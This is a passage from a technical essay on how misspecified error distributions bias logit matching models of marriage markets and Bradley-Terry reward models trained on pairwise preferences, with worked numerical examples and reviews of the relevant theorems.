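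With the smaller complementarity, equal groups and no couple-specific error, the logit model predicts about 87 high-school couples, 94 of each mixed kind and 107 college couples. Suppose that every kind then becomes 15 per cent more common.

| | True value | Logit estimate after the increase |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus, both high school | 0.5 | 1.80 |
| Surplus, mixed | 1.0 | 2.78 |
| Surplus, both college | 1.6 | 3.86 |
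| Complementarity | 0.1 | 0.10 |

The three surpluses come out between 2.4 and 3.6 times too large, while the complementarity does not change.

The bias is small, so the estimates are robust on average over many datasets, but each one is imprecise. Each of these datasets would contain about 380 marriages, which implies a standard error of about 0.4 for a complementarity of 0.1. An economist with one such dataset could easily get the sign wrong.

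Chiappori and colleagues also find that men's estimated share of the surplus stays close to one half in equally educated couples, even when the couple-specific error is the only error left. This is weaker evidence than it might seem, because they looked at the markets with equal groups, where men and women are interchangeable. The average share in those markets has to be about one half whether or not the fitted model is right.

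### Why small departures may do little harm

Chiappori and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that a small amount of non-separability does little damage. Suppose that $\nu_{ij}$ is distributed symmetrically around zero. Then $-\nu_{ij}$ has the same distribution, and replacing $\sigma$ with $-\sigma$ leaves a large market unchanged. Any bias must therefore be the same at $\sigma$ and $-\sigma$. If the bias is also a smooth function of $\sigma$, it can have no linear term near zero, so

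$$\text{bias} \approx c\,\sigma^2$$

for some constant $c$. Halving $\sigma$ cuts the bias to a quarter. This sounds a little better than it is, because the couple-specific share of the variance is itself proportional to $\sigma^2$. In terms of that share, the bias grows in simple proportion.

The argument doesn't strictly cover their own simulations, because these drew $\nu_{ij}$ from a Gumbel distribution, which isn't symmetric. It also assumes that the matching remains a smooth function of $\sigma$ as the market grows. This seems doubtful if the couple-specific error has no upper limit, because almost nobody would then stay single in a large enough market, however small $\sigma$ was. Menzel had to rule out the same outcome. The argument is therefore probably reliable over a smaller range of $\sigma$ in larger markets, at least for the surplus of a single kind of couple. For complementarity,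 the researchers offer only a conjecture, which the simulations support. It is based on the idea that all kinds of couple become more common together.

A cleaner result holds in the special case where partners' traits are normally distributed and the surplus is a sum of products of those traits. Leaving out a trait then doesn't bias the estimated effects of the others, provided that it is independent of them and interacts only with the same trait in the partner, which is also left out. An economist studying education could ignore height if it were independent of education and interacted only with the partner's height. Leaving out income would bias the estimated effect of education, which would include part of the effect of income because the two are correlated.

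### Which estimates survive which mistakes

The two studies are compatible. In the separability simulations, omitting the couple-specific error badly biased the estimated surplus of each kind of couple but hardly affected complementarity. Whether a misspecification matters therefore depends on what the economist wants to know. This omission is probably tolerable when the question is whether people tend to marry their own type, but not when it is how much marriage is worth relative to single life. Galichon and colleagues measured the error in all the surplus weights together, so we can't tell from their result whether some combination of the weights was free of the bias.

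Complementarity is not robust to every mistake, however. It survives a missing couple-specific error because that error affects all four kinds of couple alike, and correlated errors do not work that way. Suppose that urban and rural graduates form a group on each side of a nested logit market. The formulas in Galichon and Salanié's 2022 paper then imply that the complementarity between the urban and rural types is

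$$(\lambda_m + \lambda_w)\,\log\frac{\mu_{11}\,\mu_{22}}{\mu_{12}\,\mu_{21}},$$

where $\lambda_m$ and $\lambda_w$ are the men's and women's values of the nested model's $\lambda$, which is lower when errors are more correlated. Ordinary logit sets both to 1. If both are really 0.5, an economist who assumes logit will report twice the true complementarity, though with the correct sign.

Neither simulation study includes errors correlated across types. Galichon and Salanié did simulate a market with such errors, with 20 types on each side and nest parameters of 0.5, and fitted the correct nested model to it. They found 10,000 households far too few for reliable estimates. With 100,000 households, the estimated nest parameters were still too low, and some were negative. The estimates were much better with a million households.

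They did not fit ordinary logit to these data, so the exercise doesn't measure the bias from ignoring the correlation. They suggest that staying with logit may be better when samples are small, as in matching between firms, and cite an earlier version of the separability simulations as encouraging. But those simulations kept the errors independent across types, so they provide little evidence about whether logit is safe when the errors are correlated.

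A later version of *Estimating Separable Matching Models* points out that separability can hold for detailed types but fail when the data merge them. For example, it might hold for types that combine age and education but fail if the data leave out the men's ages. The missing ages would create an interaction between the partners' unobserved traits. Because people tend to marry someone near their own age, this interaction would have a pattern, whereas the couple-specific errors in the simulations were pure noise. The estimates of complementarity may therefore not be as robust in this case, which must be common in practice.

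The largest remaining gap is evidence from real markets. Galichon and colleagues plan to repeat well-known estimates of sorting by education, income and ethnicity with normal and nested logit errors. That would show how much the estimates depend on the logit assumption, but not which of them is right, because the true surplus in these markets is unknown.

### Rare kinds of couple

Sampling noise can hide all of these biases when some kinds of couple are rare. Chiappori and colleagues work this out for a logit market with two types on each side and no data on singles. If $p_{xy}$ is the share of marriages between types $x$ and $y$, the variance of the estimated complementarity from $n$ marriages is approximately

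$$\frac{4}{n}\left(\frac{1}{p_{11}}+\frac{1}{p_{12}}+\frac{1}{p_{21}}+\frac{1}{p_{22}}\right).$$

The variance is smallest when the four shares are equal. It is then $64/n$, so a standard error of 0.1 requires at least 6,400 marriages. A 7 per cent bias in a complementarity of 1.0 would be 0.07, and it would take about 13,000 marriages just to bring the standard error down to that size.

The rarest kind of couple contributes most to the variance. If the data contain $c$ such couples, they alone contribute $4/c$, so the standard error is larger than $2/\sqrt{c}$. With 100 such couples, it is above 0.2, even if the dataset contains millions of other marriages. Choo and Siow's data covered people aged 16 to 75, and most couples were close in age, so many combinations of ages were rare or absent.

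Chiappori and colleagues suggest dropping the rarest combinations, cautiously inflating their counts or giving them less weight, and say more work is needed to find out which is best. Combinations with no couples are a bigger problem, because the logit formula takes the logarithm of zero. *Estimating Separable Matching Models* proposes adding a small number to every count, which makes no difference in the limit as the data grow. The Poisson regression needs no such adjustment, but it works only with logit errors. Economists with sparse data therefore have a practical reason to assume logit, even though they can hardly test the assumption with such data.

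## Theory for pairwise comparisons when one common link has the wrong shape

The effect of a wrong error distribution is easier to trace for an annotator comparing two responses than for a person in a marriage market, because the annotator's choice is simpler. Suppose the errors are independent draws from the same non-Gumbel distribution for every annotator, prompt and pair. All comparisons then share one link function $F$, increasing and symmetric with $F(0) = 1/2$, but not logistic. For any single pair, a Bradley-Terry fit recovers the correct order but misestimates the size of the gap. With more than two responses, the result also depends on which pairs annotators compare, and some comparison designs produce the wrong order too.

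### Two responses

With enough judgements of one pair, a Bradley-Terry fit converts the true win rate $F(d)$, where $d$ is the true reward gap, into its log-odds:

$$g(d) = \log\frac{F(d)}{1-F(d)}.$$

The function $g$ is increasing, so the order is right, but $g(d)$ equals $d$ at every gap only if $F$ is the logistic function. *Sign-SZPO* (2025), which proposes a training method for unknown links, similarly notes that an older method that assumes a logistic link gets the sign of a difference in value right, but not its size, when the link is wrong.

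Near zero, any smooth link is almost a straight line, so $g(d) \approx 4F'(0)\,d$. If all the pairs are close contests, a wrong link distorts little except the scale. The shape distortion comes from lopsided pairs, as the table shows for two possible links.

| Win rate of the better response | Gap under Bradley-Terry | True gap if error differences are standard normal | True gap if one label in ten is random |
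|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.67 | 1.25 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.28 | 2.83 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.33 | impossible |

With normal errors, the Bradley-Terry gap is 1.60 times the true gap at a win rate of 60 per cent and 1.98 times at 99 per cent. The normal distribution has thinner tails than the logistic distribution that Bradley-Terry assumes, so upsets are rarer and the model exaggerates large gaps more than small ones.

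The last column describes annotators who choose logistically nine times in ten and otherwise flip a coin. Their link, $F(d) = 0.05 + 0.9\,\sigma(d)$, distorts gaps in the opposite direction. Take two pairs with true gaps of 2 and 4, each compared directly. The better responses win 84.3 and 93.4 per cent of the time, so a Bradley-Terry fit estimates gaps of 1.68 and 2.65. The second gap is estimated to be only 1.58 times the first, when it is actually twice as large. Because no response can win more than 95 per cent of the time, the estimated gap for a directly compared pair can't exceed 2.94, however much better one response is.

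A few careless labels can therefore matter as much as the choice between logit and probit. The direction of the bias also depends on how often annotators pick a much worse response, so it can't be generalized to all Bradley-Terry models.

### Three or more responses

A logit model can always match the win rate of a single pair exactly, but when the true link is different, it usually cannot match all three win rates among three responses, because the score gap between the best and the worst must equal the sum of the two smaller gaps. Suppose the true link is probit and responses L, M and H have true rewards of 0, 1 and 3. The reward gaps are 1 (L to M), 2 (M to H) and 3 (L to H), and the corresponding win rates have the log-odds already calculated for normal errors, which are 1.67, 3.76 and 6.61. The logit scores would need gaps equal to these log-odds, but the first two sum to 5.43 rather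 than 6.61, so no three scores can reproduce all three win rates.

The mismatch gets worse as responses are added. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that $n$ responses have $n(n-1)/2$ separate win rates but only $n-1$ free gaps between scores. For example, ten responses have 45 win rates but only nine free gaps.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what the fit does instead. Let $p_{ij}$ be the true probability that response $i$ beats response $j$, and let $n_{ij}$ be how often annotators compare them. With unlimited data, Bradley-Terry training finds the scores $s$ that minimise

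$$\sum_{i<j} n_{ij}\left[p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{\sigma(s_i-s_j)} + (1-p_{ij})\log\frac{1-p_{ij}}{1-\sigma(s_i-s_j)}\right].$$

The expression in brackets is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and fitted outcome distributions for one comparison. The fitted win rates are therefore a projection of the true ones, meaning the closest set that a Bradley-Terry model can produce when pairs are weighted by how often annotators compare them.

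If the logit assumption holds and the compared pairs link all the responses together, every term can be zero at once and the weights make no difference. If the assumption fails, the fit has to accept larger errors on some pairs to reduce errors on others, and the weights determine the balance. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) describes this as a general feature of regression, where the distribution of the explanatory variables affects what a model estimates only if the model is misspecified.

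For L, M and H, the effect of the design is large.

| Pairs compared, equally often | Fitted gap from L to M | Fitted gap from M to H | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1.69 | 3.88 | 2.30 |
| L–M and M–H | 1.67 | 3.76 | 2.25 |
| L–M and L–H | 1.67 | 4.94 | 2.96 |
| L–H and M–H | 2.85 | 3.76 | 1.32 |

The true gaps are 1 and 2, so the true ratio is 2. The responses, the annotators and the link are the same in every row, yet the recovered ratio ranges from 1.3 to 3.0. A developer comparing the value of the step from M to H with that of the step from L to M could get quite different impressions from two equally large datasets.

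The misfit is also hard to detect. When annotators compare all three pairs, the fitted win rates are 84.4, 98.0 and 99.6 per cent, and the true ones are 84.1, 97.7 and 99.9 per cent. A likelihood-ratio test would need roughly 3,000 judgements of each pair to have an 80 per cent chance of rejecting the Bradley-Terry model at the 5 per cent level. In the other three designs, the model fits the win rates exactly, because two gaps can always reproduce two win rates.

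Pukdee and colleagues checked the projection result in a simulation with 16 items. They built preferences that no Bradley-Terry model could represent, but whose projection was a known set of scores between −1 and 1. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the typical distance between the learned scores and this projection fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The average error in the predicted win rates fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points, compared with a fall to 2.8 points when the preferences did follow a Bradley-Terry model. The simulation confirms that the learned scores approach the projection, but it doesn't measure how far the projection is from anybody's true rewards, because the researchers chose the distorted preferences to keep the projection the same.

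They also identify a case where the logistic form holds by construction. Suppose a developer draws the chosen response for each prompt from one distribution, $p_+$, and independently draws the rejected response from another, $p_-$. The resulting preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model exactly, with reward $\log\left(p_+(y)/p_-(y)\right)$. Some developers produce comparisons in roughly this way, by pairing the outputs of a "good" and a "bad" generator. But this reward measures how much more often the good generator produces a response than the bad one does, which may have little to do with how much anyone values the response. The two draws are also not independent if the developer makes the good response by editing the bad one.

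### A sparse design can reverse the order

The scores came out in the right order in all the examples so far, but they don't have to. Suppose the link is probit and the true rewards of four responses are 1.9 for A, 2.0 for B, 1.0 for C and 0 for D. Annotators compare A only with D, B only with C, and C with D.

These comparisons form a chain with no loops, so the fit reproduces all three win rates exactly. With D's score set to zero, A scores $g(1.9) = 3.52$. B is connected to D only through C, so its score is the sum of two smaller log-odds, $g(1) + g(1) = 3.34$. The model therefore ranks A above B, although B is better. If annotators compared the two directly, B would win 54 per cent of the time, but the model predicts that A would win 54.6 per cent. More comparisons of the same three pairs would make the estimated scores more precise but would not correct the ranking.

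The reversal happens because the probit log-odds grow faster than the gap. One step of 2 therefore counts for more than two steps of 1, which favours responses that annotators compare directly with something much worse. In this design, any A with a true reward between about 1.82 and 2 would rank above B.

Longer chains allow larger mistakes. If B were worth 4 and connected to D by four steps of 1, B would score 6.67, and any A worth more than 3.02 would score higher.

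If one label in ten is random, the bias instead favours responses linked to D through a chain of comparisons. Two steps of 2 add up to a fitted score of 3.36, while a direct comparison can give at most 2.94. A response worth 10 that annotators compare only with D would therefore rank below a response worth 4 that is two steps away.

Comparing A with B directly can correct their order. If annotators compare this pair as often as the others, the scores in the probit example become 3.31 for A and 3.44 for B, which is the right order. The gaps between scores are still distorted, but the ranking of A and B no longer relies only on indirect comparisons.

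### Why a balanced design keeps the order

If annotators compare every pair equally often, the fitted scores are in the right order for any common link. The proof uses a property of the Bradley-Terry loss. At its minimum, the derivative with respect to each score $s_i$ is zero, which gives

$$\sum_{j \neq i} n_{ij}\,\sigma(s_i - s_j) = \sum_{j \neq i} n_{ij}\,p_{ij}.$$

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for response $i$, and the right side is the observed number. Fitted win totals therefore equal observed ones, even when the fitted win rates for individual pairs are wrong.

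Now let all the $n_{ij}$ be equal, so that they cancel, and substitute the true link, $p_{ij} = F(r_i - r_j)$. Adding $\sigma(0) = 1/2$ to the left side and $F(0) = 1/2$ to the right side extends both sums to include $j = i$:

$$\sum_{\text{all } j}\sigma(s_i - s_j) = \sum_{\text{all } j}F(r_i - r_j).$$

Every response is now compared with the same set of responses, including itself. Define $H(s) = \sum_j \sigma(s - s_j)$ and $G(r) = \sum_j F(r - r_j)$. Both functions are increasing, and neither depends on $i$. The equation becomes $H(s_i) = G(r_i)$ for every response, so a response with a higher true reward has a higher fitted score.

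Half of this argument is that the Bradley-Terry model ranks teams by their won-lost record when the schedule is balanced. Sports statisticians know this well, and *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* calls it a "familiar result". According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023), Bradley-Terry is the only pairwise model in which the number of wins carries all the information about the scores. The other half is that, under a common link, better responses win more often in a balanced design.

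The proof does not require exact balance. If a developer samples two responses to a prompt independently from the same language model, which produces response $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, annotators see the pair $i, j$ in proportion to $\pi_i\pi_j$. The factor $\pi_i$ cancels from both sides of the equation for response $i$, leaving the same weights $\pi_j$ on the opponents of every response. The rest of the proof is unchanged. Developers often collect comparisons this way. The guarantee does not extend to designs that choose pairs deliberately, such as matching each new response with the current favourite.

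The proof also assumes that every response can have its own score. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) studies a case where this assumption fails, direct preference optimisation with a policy that has too few parameters to express every reward function. In its example, the true link is logistic and three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, but the policy can only give them rewards of the form $\alpha$, $-\alpha$ and 0.

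If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses, the fitted $\alpha$ is close to 1. The best response then gets the lowest reward, and training makes it less likely. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the same loss gives $\alpha \approx -0.43$. This ranks the best response first but puts the response worth 1 below the response worth 0. No value of $\alpha$ orders all three correctly, so balancing the comparisons can't fix a reward function that is too rigid.

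The result also does not hold without a common link. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives an example with two groups of two responses, in which the log-odds favour the first group on average but the Bradley-Terry fit gives the second group the higher mean reward. One pair with a 98 per cent win rate dominates the average log-odds but counts for less in the fit, which balances win rates. The example's preferences are circular, so no common link could have produced them.

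### Linear rewards and the Ruud and Li–Duan theorems

Reward models compute each response's score from features of the text instead of fitting a separate free score for each response, so they can score responses that no annotator has seen. The simplest version is a linear reward, $r(y) = w\cdot\phi(y)$, where $\phi(y)$ is a list of features and $w$ their weights. For a pair of responses, let $z$ be the difference between their features. Bradley-Terry training is then an ordinary logistic regression of the annotator's choice on $z$.

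Econometricians have long asked whether logistic regression recovers the right weights when the errors aren't logistic. In 1983, Paul Ruud gave conditions under which it recovers them up to a common multiple. Li and Duan (1989), in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation*, proved a more general version, which needs three conditions in addition to the outcome depending on the features only through $w\cdot z$:

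- The loss is a convex function of the predicted gap, which is true of the Bradley-Terry loss.
- The expected loss has a proper minimum.
- For any other weights $b$, the average of $b\cdot z$ among pairs with the same true gap $w\cdot z$ is a linear function of that gap.

If they hold, the fitted weights converge to $c\,w$ for some constant $c$. All reward gaps are wrong by the same factor $c$, so the wrong link causes a scale distortion but no shape distortion.

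The reason is Jensen's inequality, which says that the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average. Under the common link, annotators' choices among pairs with the same true gap don't depend on anything else about the pair. For any candidate weights $b$, variation in the predicted gap $b\cdot z$ among these pairs therefore only adds to the expected loss, and replacing each prediction with the group's average can't make the fit worse. By the third condition, this average is a multiple of $w\cdot z$, with no intercept because the order of the two responses is arbitrary. So some multiple of the true weights fits at least as well as any other candidate.

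The theorem did not establish that the constant $c$ is positive, so the fit could have lost the effect of the features ($c = 0$) or reversed it ($c < 0$). Chang, Park and Yan (2025) prove in *Slope Consistency of Quasi-Maximum Likelihood Estimator for Binary Choice Models* that $c$ is positive under standard conditions, including a feature that can take any value. They point out that Ruud assumed a suitable solution existed and that Li and Duan didn't rule out a negative constant.

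*Omitted Variables and Misspecified Disturbances in the Logit Model* (Cramer, 2005) measured the change of scale by fitting logistic regressions to simulated choices with several error distributions of equal variance. The choices depended on two independent, normally distributed features, each with a true weight of 1. Over 100 samples of 3,000 choices, the average estimate was 0.96 with normal errors, 1.03 with heavy-tailed errors and 0.84 with errors that took only two values. The estimated effect of a feature on the probability of a choice hardly changed.

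These distortions are mild, but the simulation provides little evidence about relative weights. The two features had the same distribution and the same true weight, so their estimates would have been equal on average even if the theorem were false.

The third condition matters most. It holds when $z$ has an elliptical distribution, such as the multivariate normal, in which the contours of equal probability are ellipses. It fails in the four-response example. Free scores are a linear reward in which each response has its own indicator feature, so $z$ has a 1 for one response, a −1 for the other and zeros elsewhere. A's entry in $z$ is 0 in every pair with a true gap of 1.0 and 1 in the pair with a gap of 1.9. No straight line through zero fits both, so the fitted scores are not proportional to the true ones. A's score is 1.85 times its true reward, while B's is 1.67 times.

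Cramer quotes Ruud's own view that the assumption is "too restrictive to be generally applicable". In *A Bias Bound for Least Squares Linear Regression*, Duan and Li (1991) show that ordinary linear regression may get the relative weights wrong when the condition fails, and they bound the error. Chang and colleagues explain that analysts can also reweight the observations until their features look approximately normal. This would be difficult with the thousands of features in a language model.

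The signs of the weights are more robust. Guggisberg (2018), in *Misspecified Discrete Choice Models and Huber-White Standard Errors*, derives conditions under which a misspecified logit model still recovers the sign of each weight, and he describes them as easily satisfied. If they hold, a developer could trust the model's estimate that annotators like accuracy and dislike padding. But the signs alone can't rank an accurate but padded response against a concise one with a small mistake, because that ranking depends on the ratio of the two weights.

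### Do neural reward models meet these conditions?

Neural reward models are usually trained on very sparse comparisons. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* contrasts them with a public leaderboard on which 130 language models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 per model. In a typical reward-modelling dataset, annotators compare each response only once, so $N$ responses yield $N/2$ comparisons. These comparisons link each response only to the one it was paired with, not to responses to other prompts or even to a third response to the same prompt. The model can relate responses from different pairs only through the features they share.

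The theorem most closely fits a reward model that trains only a linear layer on top of a frozen language model. The features are then the language model's internal representations of the responses, so whether the theorem applies depends on whether differences between these representations are roughly elliptically distributed.

This is plausible if the reward gap is the sum of many small and largely unrelated differences, because no single feature then predicts much of the total. It is less plausible if a few large, discrete features dominate, such as whether a response refuses the request, contains working code or gets the final answer right. A refusal might explain most of the largest gaps and almost none of the small ones, much like A's indicator in the four-response example. Safety data probably contain many such pairs, so I expect more shape distortion there than in comparisons of prose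 style.

When developers train the whole network, the features also change, so neither theorem applies directly. Two limiting cases are still informative. A network flexible enough to give every response its own score would reach the Kullback-Leibler projection for each prompt separately. With independently sampled pairs and unlimited data, it would therefore rank the responses to each prompt correctly. A network that is too rigid would behave more like the policy in Gopalan and colleagues' example, where the order depends on which pairs are common. Real reward models are large, which suggests they are nearer the flexible case, but with one pair per prompt they still have to generalise from similar prompts.

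Pukdee and colleagues provide some evidence that the choice of pairs matters in practice. They trained a reward model on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets, fitting a linear layer on fixed features from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They then tested all four models on comparisons from one of the datasets, UltraFeedback. They also measured each dataset's connectivity, which is high when the training pairs cover the differences between responses that matter in the test.

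The model trained on UltraFeedback was right 82 per cent of the time. Of the other three datasets, the one with by far the highest connectivity produced a model that was right 78 per cent of the time, against 74 and 75 per cent for the two that concentrate on safety. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a wrong link, since poor coverage would also reduce accuracy under a correct one. But it shows that developers can measure connectivity, one relevant property of a comparison design, before they rely on the rewards.

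### Recovering rewards without knowing the link

The distortions so far come from fitting a logistic curve to data that follow another curve. The comparisons may contain enough information to avoid them. Kallus (2025), *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, shows that comparisons can identify the rewards up to scale and a shift for each prompt even when the common link is unknown, provided there are at least three responses and a rich enough variety of reward gaps.

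The responses L, M and H, whose true rewards are 0, 1 and 3, illustrate the idea. If the link is unknown, their three win rates determine only the order of the gaps between rewards. With a suitably shaped link, rewards of 0, 1 and 50 would fit the data equally well. Adding a fourth response, K, with a true reward of 2, makes it possible to compare the sizes of the gaps. K beats M 84.1 per cent of the time, exactly as often as M beats L, so under a common link these two gaps must be equal. The gap from L to K is therefore twice the gap from L to M. K beats L 97.7 per cent of the time, and H beats M equally often, so the gap from M to H must also be twice the gap from L to M. This matches the true rewards and requires no assumption about the shape of the link.

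The same four responses would be enough to detect the wrong link. With a logistic link, doubling a gap that gives an 84.1 per cent win rate would give 96.6 per cent, not 97.7.

Kallus's general argument starts from two reward functions that explain the same choices, each with its own link. Their gaps must be related by an increasing function $m$, because a link can absorb any such transformation. But gaps add up under both reward functions. If $u$ is the gap between the first and second of three responses, and $v$ the gap between the second and third, then

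$$m(u) + m(v) = m(u+v).$$

This is Cauchy's functional equation. If it holds over a rich enough range of gaps, the only increasing solutions are straight lines through zero, $m(u) = au$. The two reward functions can then differ only by the factor $a$ and by a constant for each prompt. With only two responses per prompt, there are no sums of gaps to compare, and the data show only that $m(-u) = -m(u)$.

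In Kallus's theorem, "rich enough" means that for every gap $u$ in the range and every sufficiently small gap $v$, some prompt has three responses separated by $u$ and $v$, and annotators have a chance of seeing all three pairs. Different prompts can supply different combinations. This condition is demanding for a small dataset but reasonable for language models, which can produce a vast number of responses of slightly different quality.

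Gaps in coverage can still prevent identification. *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026) studies a related model in which an observed covariate, such as home advantage in sport, also affects who wins. The competitors' merits are again identified only up to scale and shift. In one example, the covariate is always either between −5 and −2 or between 2 and 5, and the data can't distinguish any two differences in merit between 0 and 1. The covariate never comes close enough to zero for such small differences to be detected.

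Not knowing the scale does little harm if the developer fixes the KL budget. Kallus proves that two reward functions with the same relative gaps lead to the same policy when the penalty weight $\beta$ is set to use up a given budget. He also shows that, under some regularity conditions, the policy error is at most proportional to the reward error that remains after the best rescaling and shift.

A standard reward model doesn't benefit from any of this, because Bradley-Terry training keeps the logistic curve fixed however much data it gets. To use the extra information, a developer has to estimate the link along with the rewards or use a method that doesn't depend on the link. Kallus develops algorithms of both kinds. They all assume that equal win rates mean equal reward gaps, which fails if annotators have different tastes or if some pairs are harder to judge than others.

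## Theory for pairwise comparisons when there is no common link

With a common link, any two pairs of responses with the same reward gap have the same win rate. This no longer holds if annotators judge some comparisons more reliably than others, if the errors for similar responses are correlated, or if annotators want different things. The fitted scores can then be in the wrong order even when annotators compare every pair equally often. Estimating the link from the data usually doesn't fix this, because there is no single link to estimate.

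### Prompts that are harder to judge

Annotators probably judge spelling corrections more reliably than legal advice. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, describe this by giving each prompt $x$ its own noise scale $q(x)$, which multiplies the Gumbel errors. The probability that an annotator prefers A is then

$$\sigma\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{q(x)}\right).$$

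A Bradley-Terry model sets $q$ to 1 for every prompt, so it recovers the true gap divided by the noise scale. The table shows three prompts, each with a true gap of 1. The last column gives the probability that a policy produces the better response after training, if it starts at even odds and is trained with a KL weight $\beta$ of 0.5.

| Noise scale | Win rate of the better response | Recovered gap | Better response after training |
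|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88.1% | 2.0 | 98.2% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 1.0 | 88.1% |
| 2 | 62.2% | 0.5 | 73.1% |

Because the factor differs from one prompt to the next, this is a scale distortion within each prompt but a shape distortion across prompts. Training changes the policy most on the prompts that are easiest to judge, which may not be the ones where a better answer matters most. Fixing the KL budget doesn't solve the problem. Kallus shows that an unknown scale is harmless under a fixed budget, but only if that scale is the same for every prompt.

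More comparisons don't help either, since doubling both the rewards and the noise on one prompt leaves every win rate unchanged. A flexible link helps only when the noise is unrelated to the prompt and the responses. For example, if half of the annotators are tired and have a noise scale of 2, and the developer assigns annotators to comparisons at random, the win rate at a gap of $d$ is the average of $\sigma(d)$ and $\sigma(d/2)$ for every pair. The developer could estimate this common link.

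Information about the strength of preferences can separate the reward gap from the noise scale. Suppose a developer knew how often annotators perceive A as better than B and how often they perceive it as better by more than one unit of reward. The log-odds of these two events are $(r_A - r_B)/q$ and $(r_A - r_B - 1)/q$. If the log-odds are 0.5 and 0, their difference gives $1/q = 0.5$, so the noise scale $q$ is 2 and the reward gap $r_A - r_B$ is 1.

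Khorasani and colleagues prove more generally that known margins identify the scale unless each margin equals the difference between two numbers, one attached to each response, in which case the unknown rewards can absorb the margins. In practice, a rating such as "slightly better" doesn't come in units of reward, and most prompts in their training data have only one pair of responses. They therefore estimate a relative scale from prompt features and don't claim that it equals the annotators' noise.

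### Differences that are hard to see

Noise can also vary between pairs of responses to the same prompt. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes comparisons that are "hard because close" from those that are "hard because hidden", where one response is much better but annotators would have to work to notice, for example by checking a citation. Both kinds produce win rates near 50 per cent, so a Bradley-Terry model treats both as small gaps in quality.

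In Xing's model, the log-odds of preferring one response to another are the reward gap times an attention multiplier, plus a default tendency to favour one response for other reasons, such as its format. The multiplier is the inverse of a noise scale. Xing gives an example with no default tendencies and three responses, A, B and C, worth 2, 1 and 0. B might be better written than C, which is easy to see, while A is more accurate than both, which takes effort to check. With multipliers of 0.4 for A against B, 0.2 for A against C and 2 for B against C, the log-odds are 0.4, 0.4 and 2.

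A therefore beats B and C 60 per cent of the time each, and B beats C 88 per cent of the time, so the better response wins a majority in every pair. But if annotators compare the three pairs equally often, the Bradley-Terry scores are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, which puts the second-best response first. With such a balanced design, the fit ranks responses by their total wins. B wins 64 per cent of its comparisons because it beats C so often, while A wins only 60 per cent.

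No common link could fit these win rates. A beats B exactly as often as it beats C, so B and C would need equal rewards, but B clearly beats C.

Xing proves that a Bradley-Terry model can fit exactly only if the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. Here, the sum from A to B to C and back to A is $0.4 + 2 - 0.4 = 2$. A dataset that passes this test may still give misleading rewards. For instance, if annotators' preference for long answers gives each response a fixed bonus for its length, the model would fit perfectly, but its scores would include the bonus.

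A larger network doesn't solve this problem. Xing shows that any set of rewards can reproduce all the win rates, given suitable default tendencies. Even without default tendencies, any rewards that agree with the majorities can reproduce the win rates, given a suitable multiplier for each pair. Better conditions for judging would help more. When attention is low, the number of labels needed to tell which of two responses is better is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the product of the multiplier and the gap, so halving attention roughly quadruples the number of labels needed.

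### Knowing only that the median error is zero

In papers from 1975 and 1985, which Kallus cites, the economist Charles Manski studied choices under very weak assumptions about the errors. Suppose a developer assumes only that the difference between the two errors in each pair has a median of zero. The distribution of that difference can otherwise be anything, and can change from pair to pair.

If the noise in a comparison has a median of zero, the better response wins more than half the time, so we can infer the sign of the reward gap from the win rate, but not its size. If A wins 73 per cent of the time, the gap could be 0.1 or 10, because one distribution with a median of zero has 73 per cent of its probability below 0.1 and another has 73 per cent below 10.

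Manski's maximum-score estimator therefore uses only signs. Like Fox's version for matching, it picks the reward function that agrees with the most comparisons. In Xing's example, Bradley-Terry ranks A, B and C incorrectly. The maximum-score estimator uses less of the data but ranks them correctly, because the correct order agrees with all three majorities.

Signs can reveal more when the reward is a simple function of a few features. Suppose the reward rises with accuracy and falls with length. If most annotators accept 300 extra words for one more point of accuracy, but most reject 400, then a point of accuracy is worth between 300 and 400 words. With enough variety in the pairs, the developer could work out this ratio exactly, but never the reward's scale. Kim and Pollard showed in 1990 that the error in such estimates shrinks only with the cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes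 eight times as much data, compared with four times for logistic regression.

Knowing the order is enough for best-of-N sampling, which generates several responses and returns the one with the highest score. Training with a KL penalty also depends on the sizes of the gaps between scores. The median assumption can also fail if annotators favour long answers for reasons that the reward should exclude, because most of them may then prefer the response with the lower reward.

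### Errors that are correlated across responses

An annotator who unusually likes one formal answer will probably like another. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, study a probit model that allows for this. Utilities have a joint normal distribution with means $\mu_i$, which play the role of rewards, and any pattern of variances and correlations. The win rate is

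$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{s_{ij}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative distribution function and $s_{ij}$ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two utilities. Correlation makes $s_{ij}$ smaller, so similar responses are easier to tell apart than dissimilar ones with the same reward gap. If every $s_{ij}$ is the same, the model has a common link, and correlation affects only the scale. Otherwise each pair has its own noise scale.

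Pairwise data can't fully determine these scales. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that, with three or more responses, infinitely many correlated probit models give the same win rates for every pair. For example, when all the means are equal, every pair splits 50–50 whatever the correlations.

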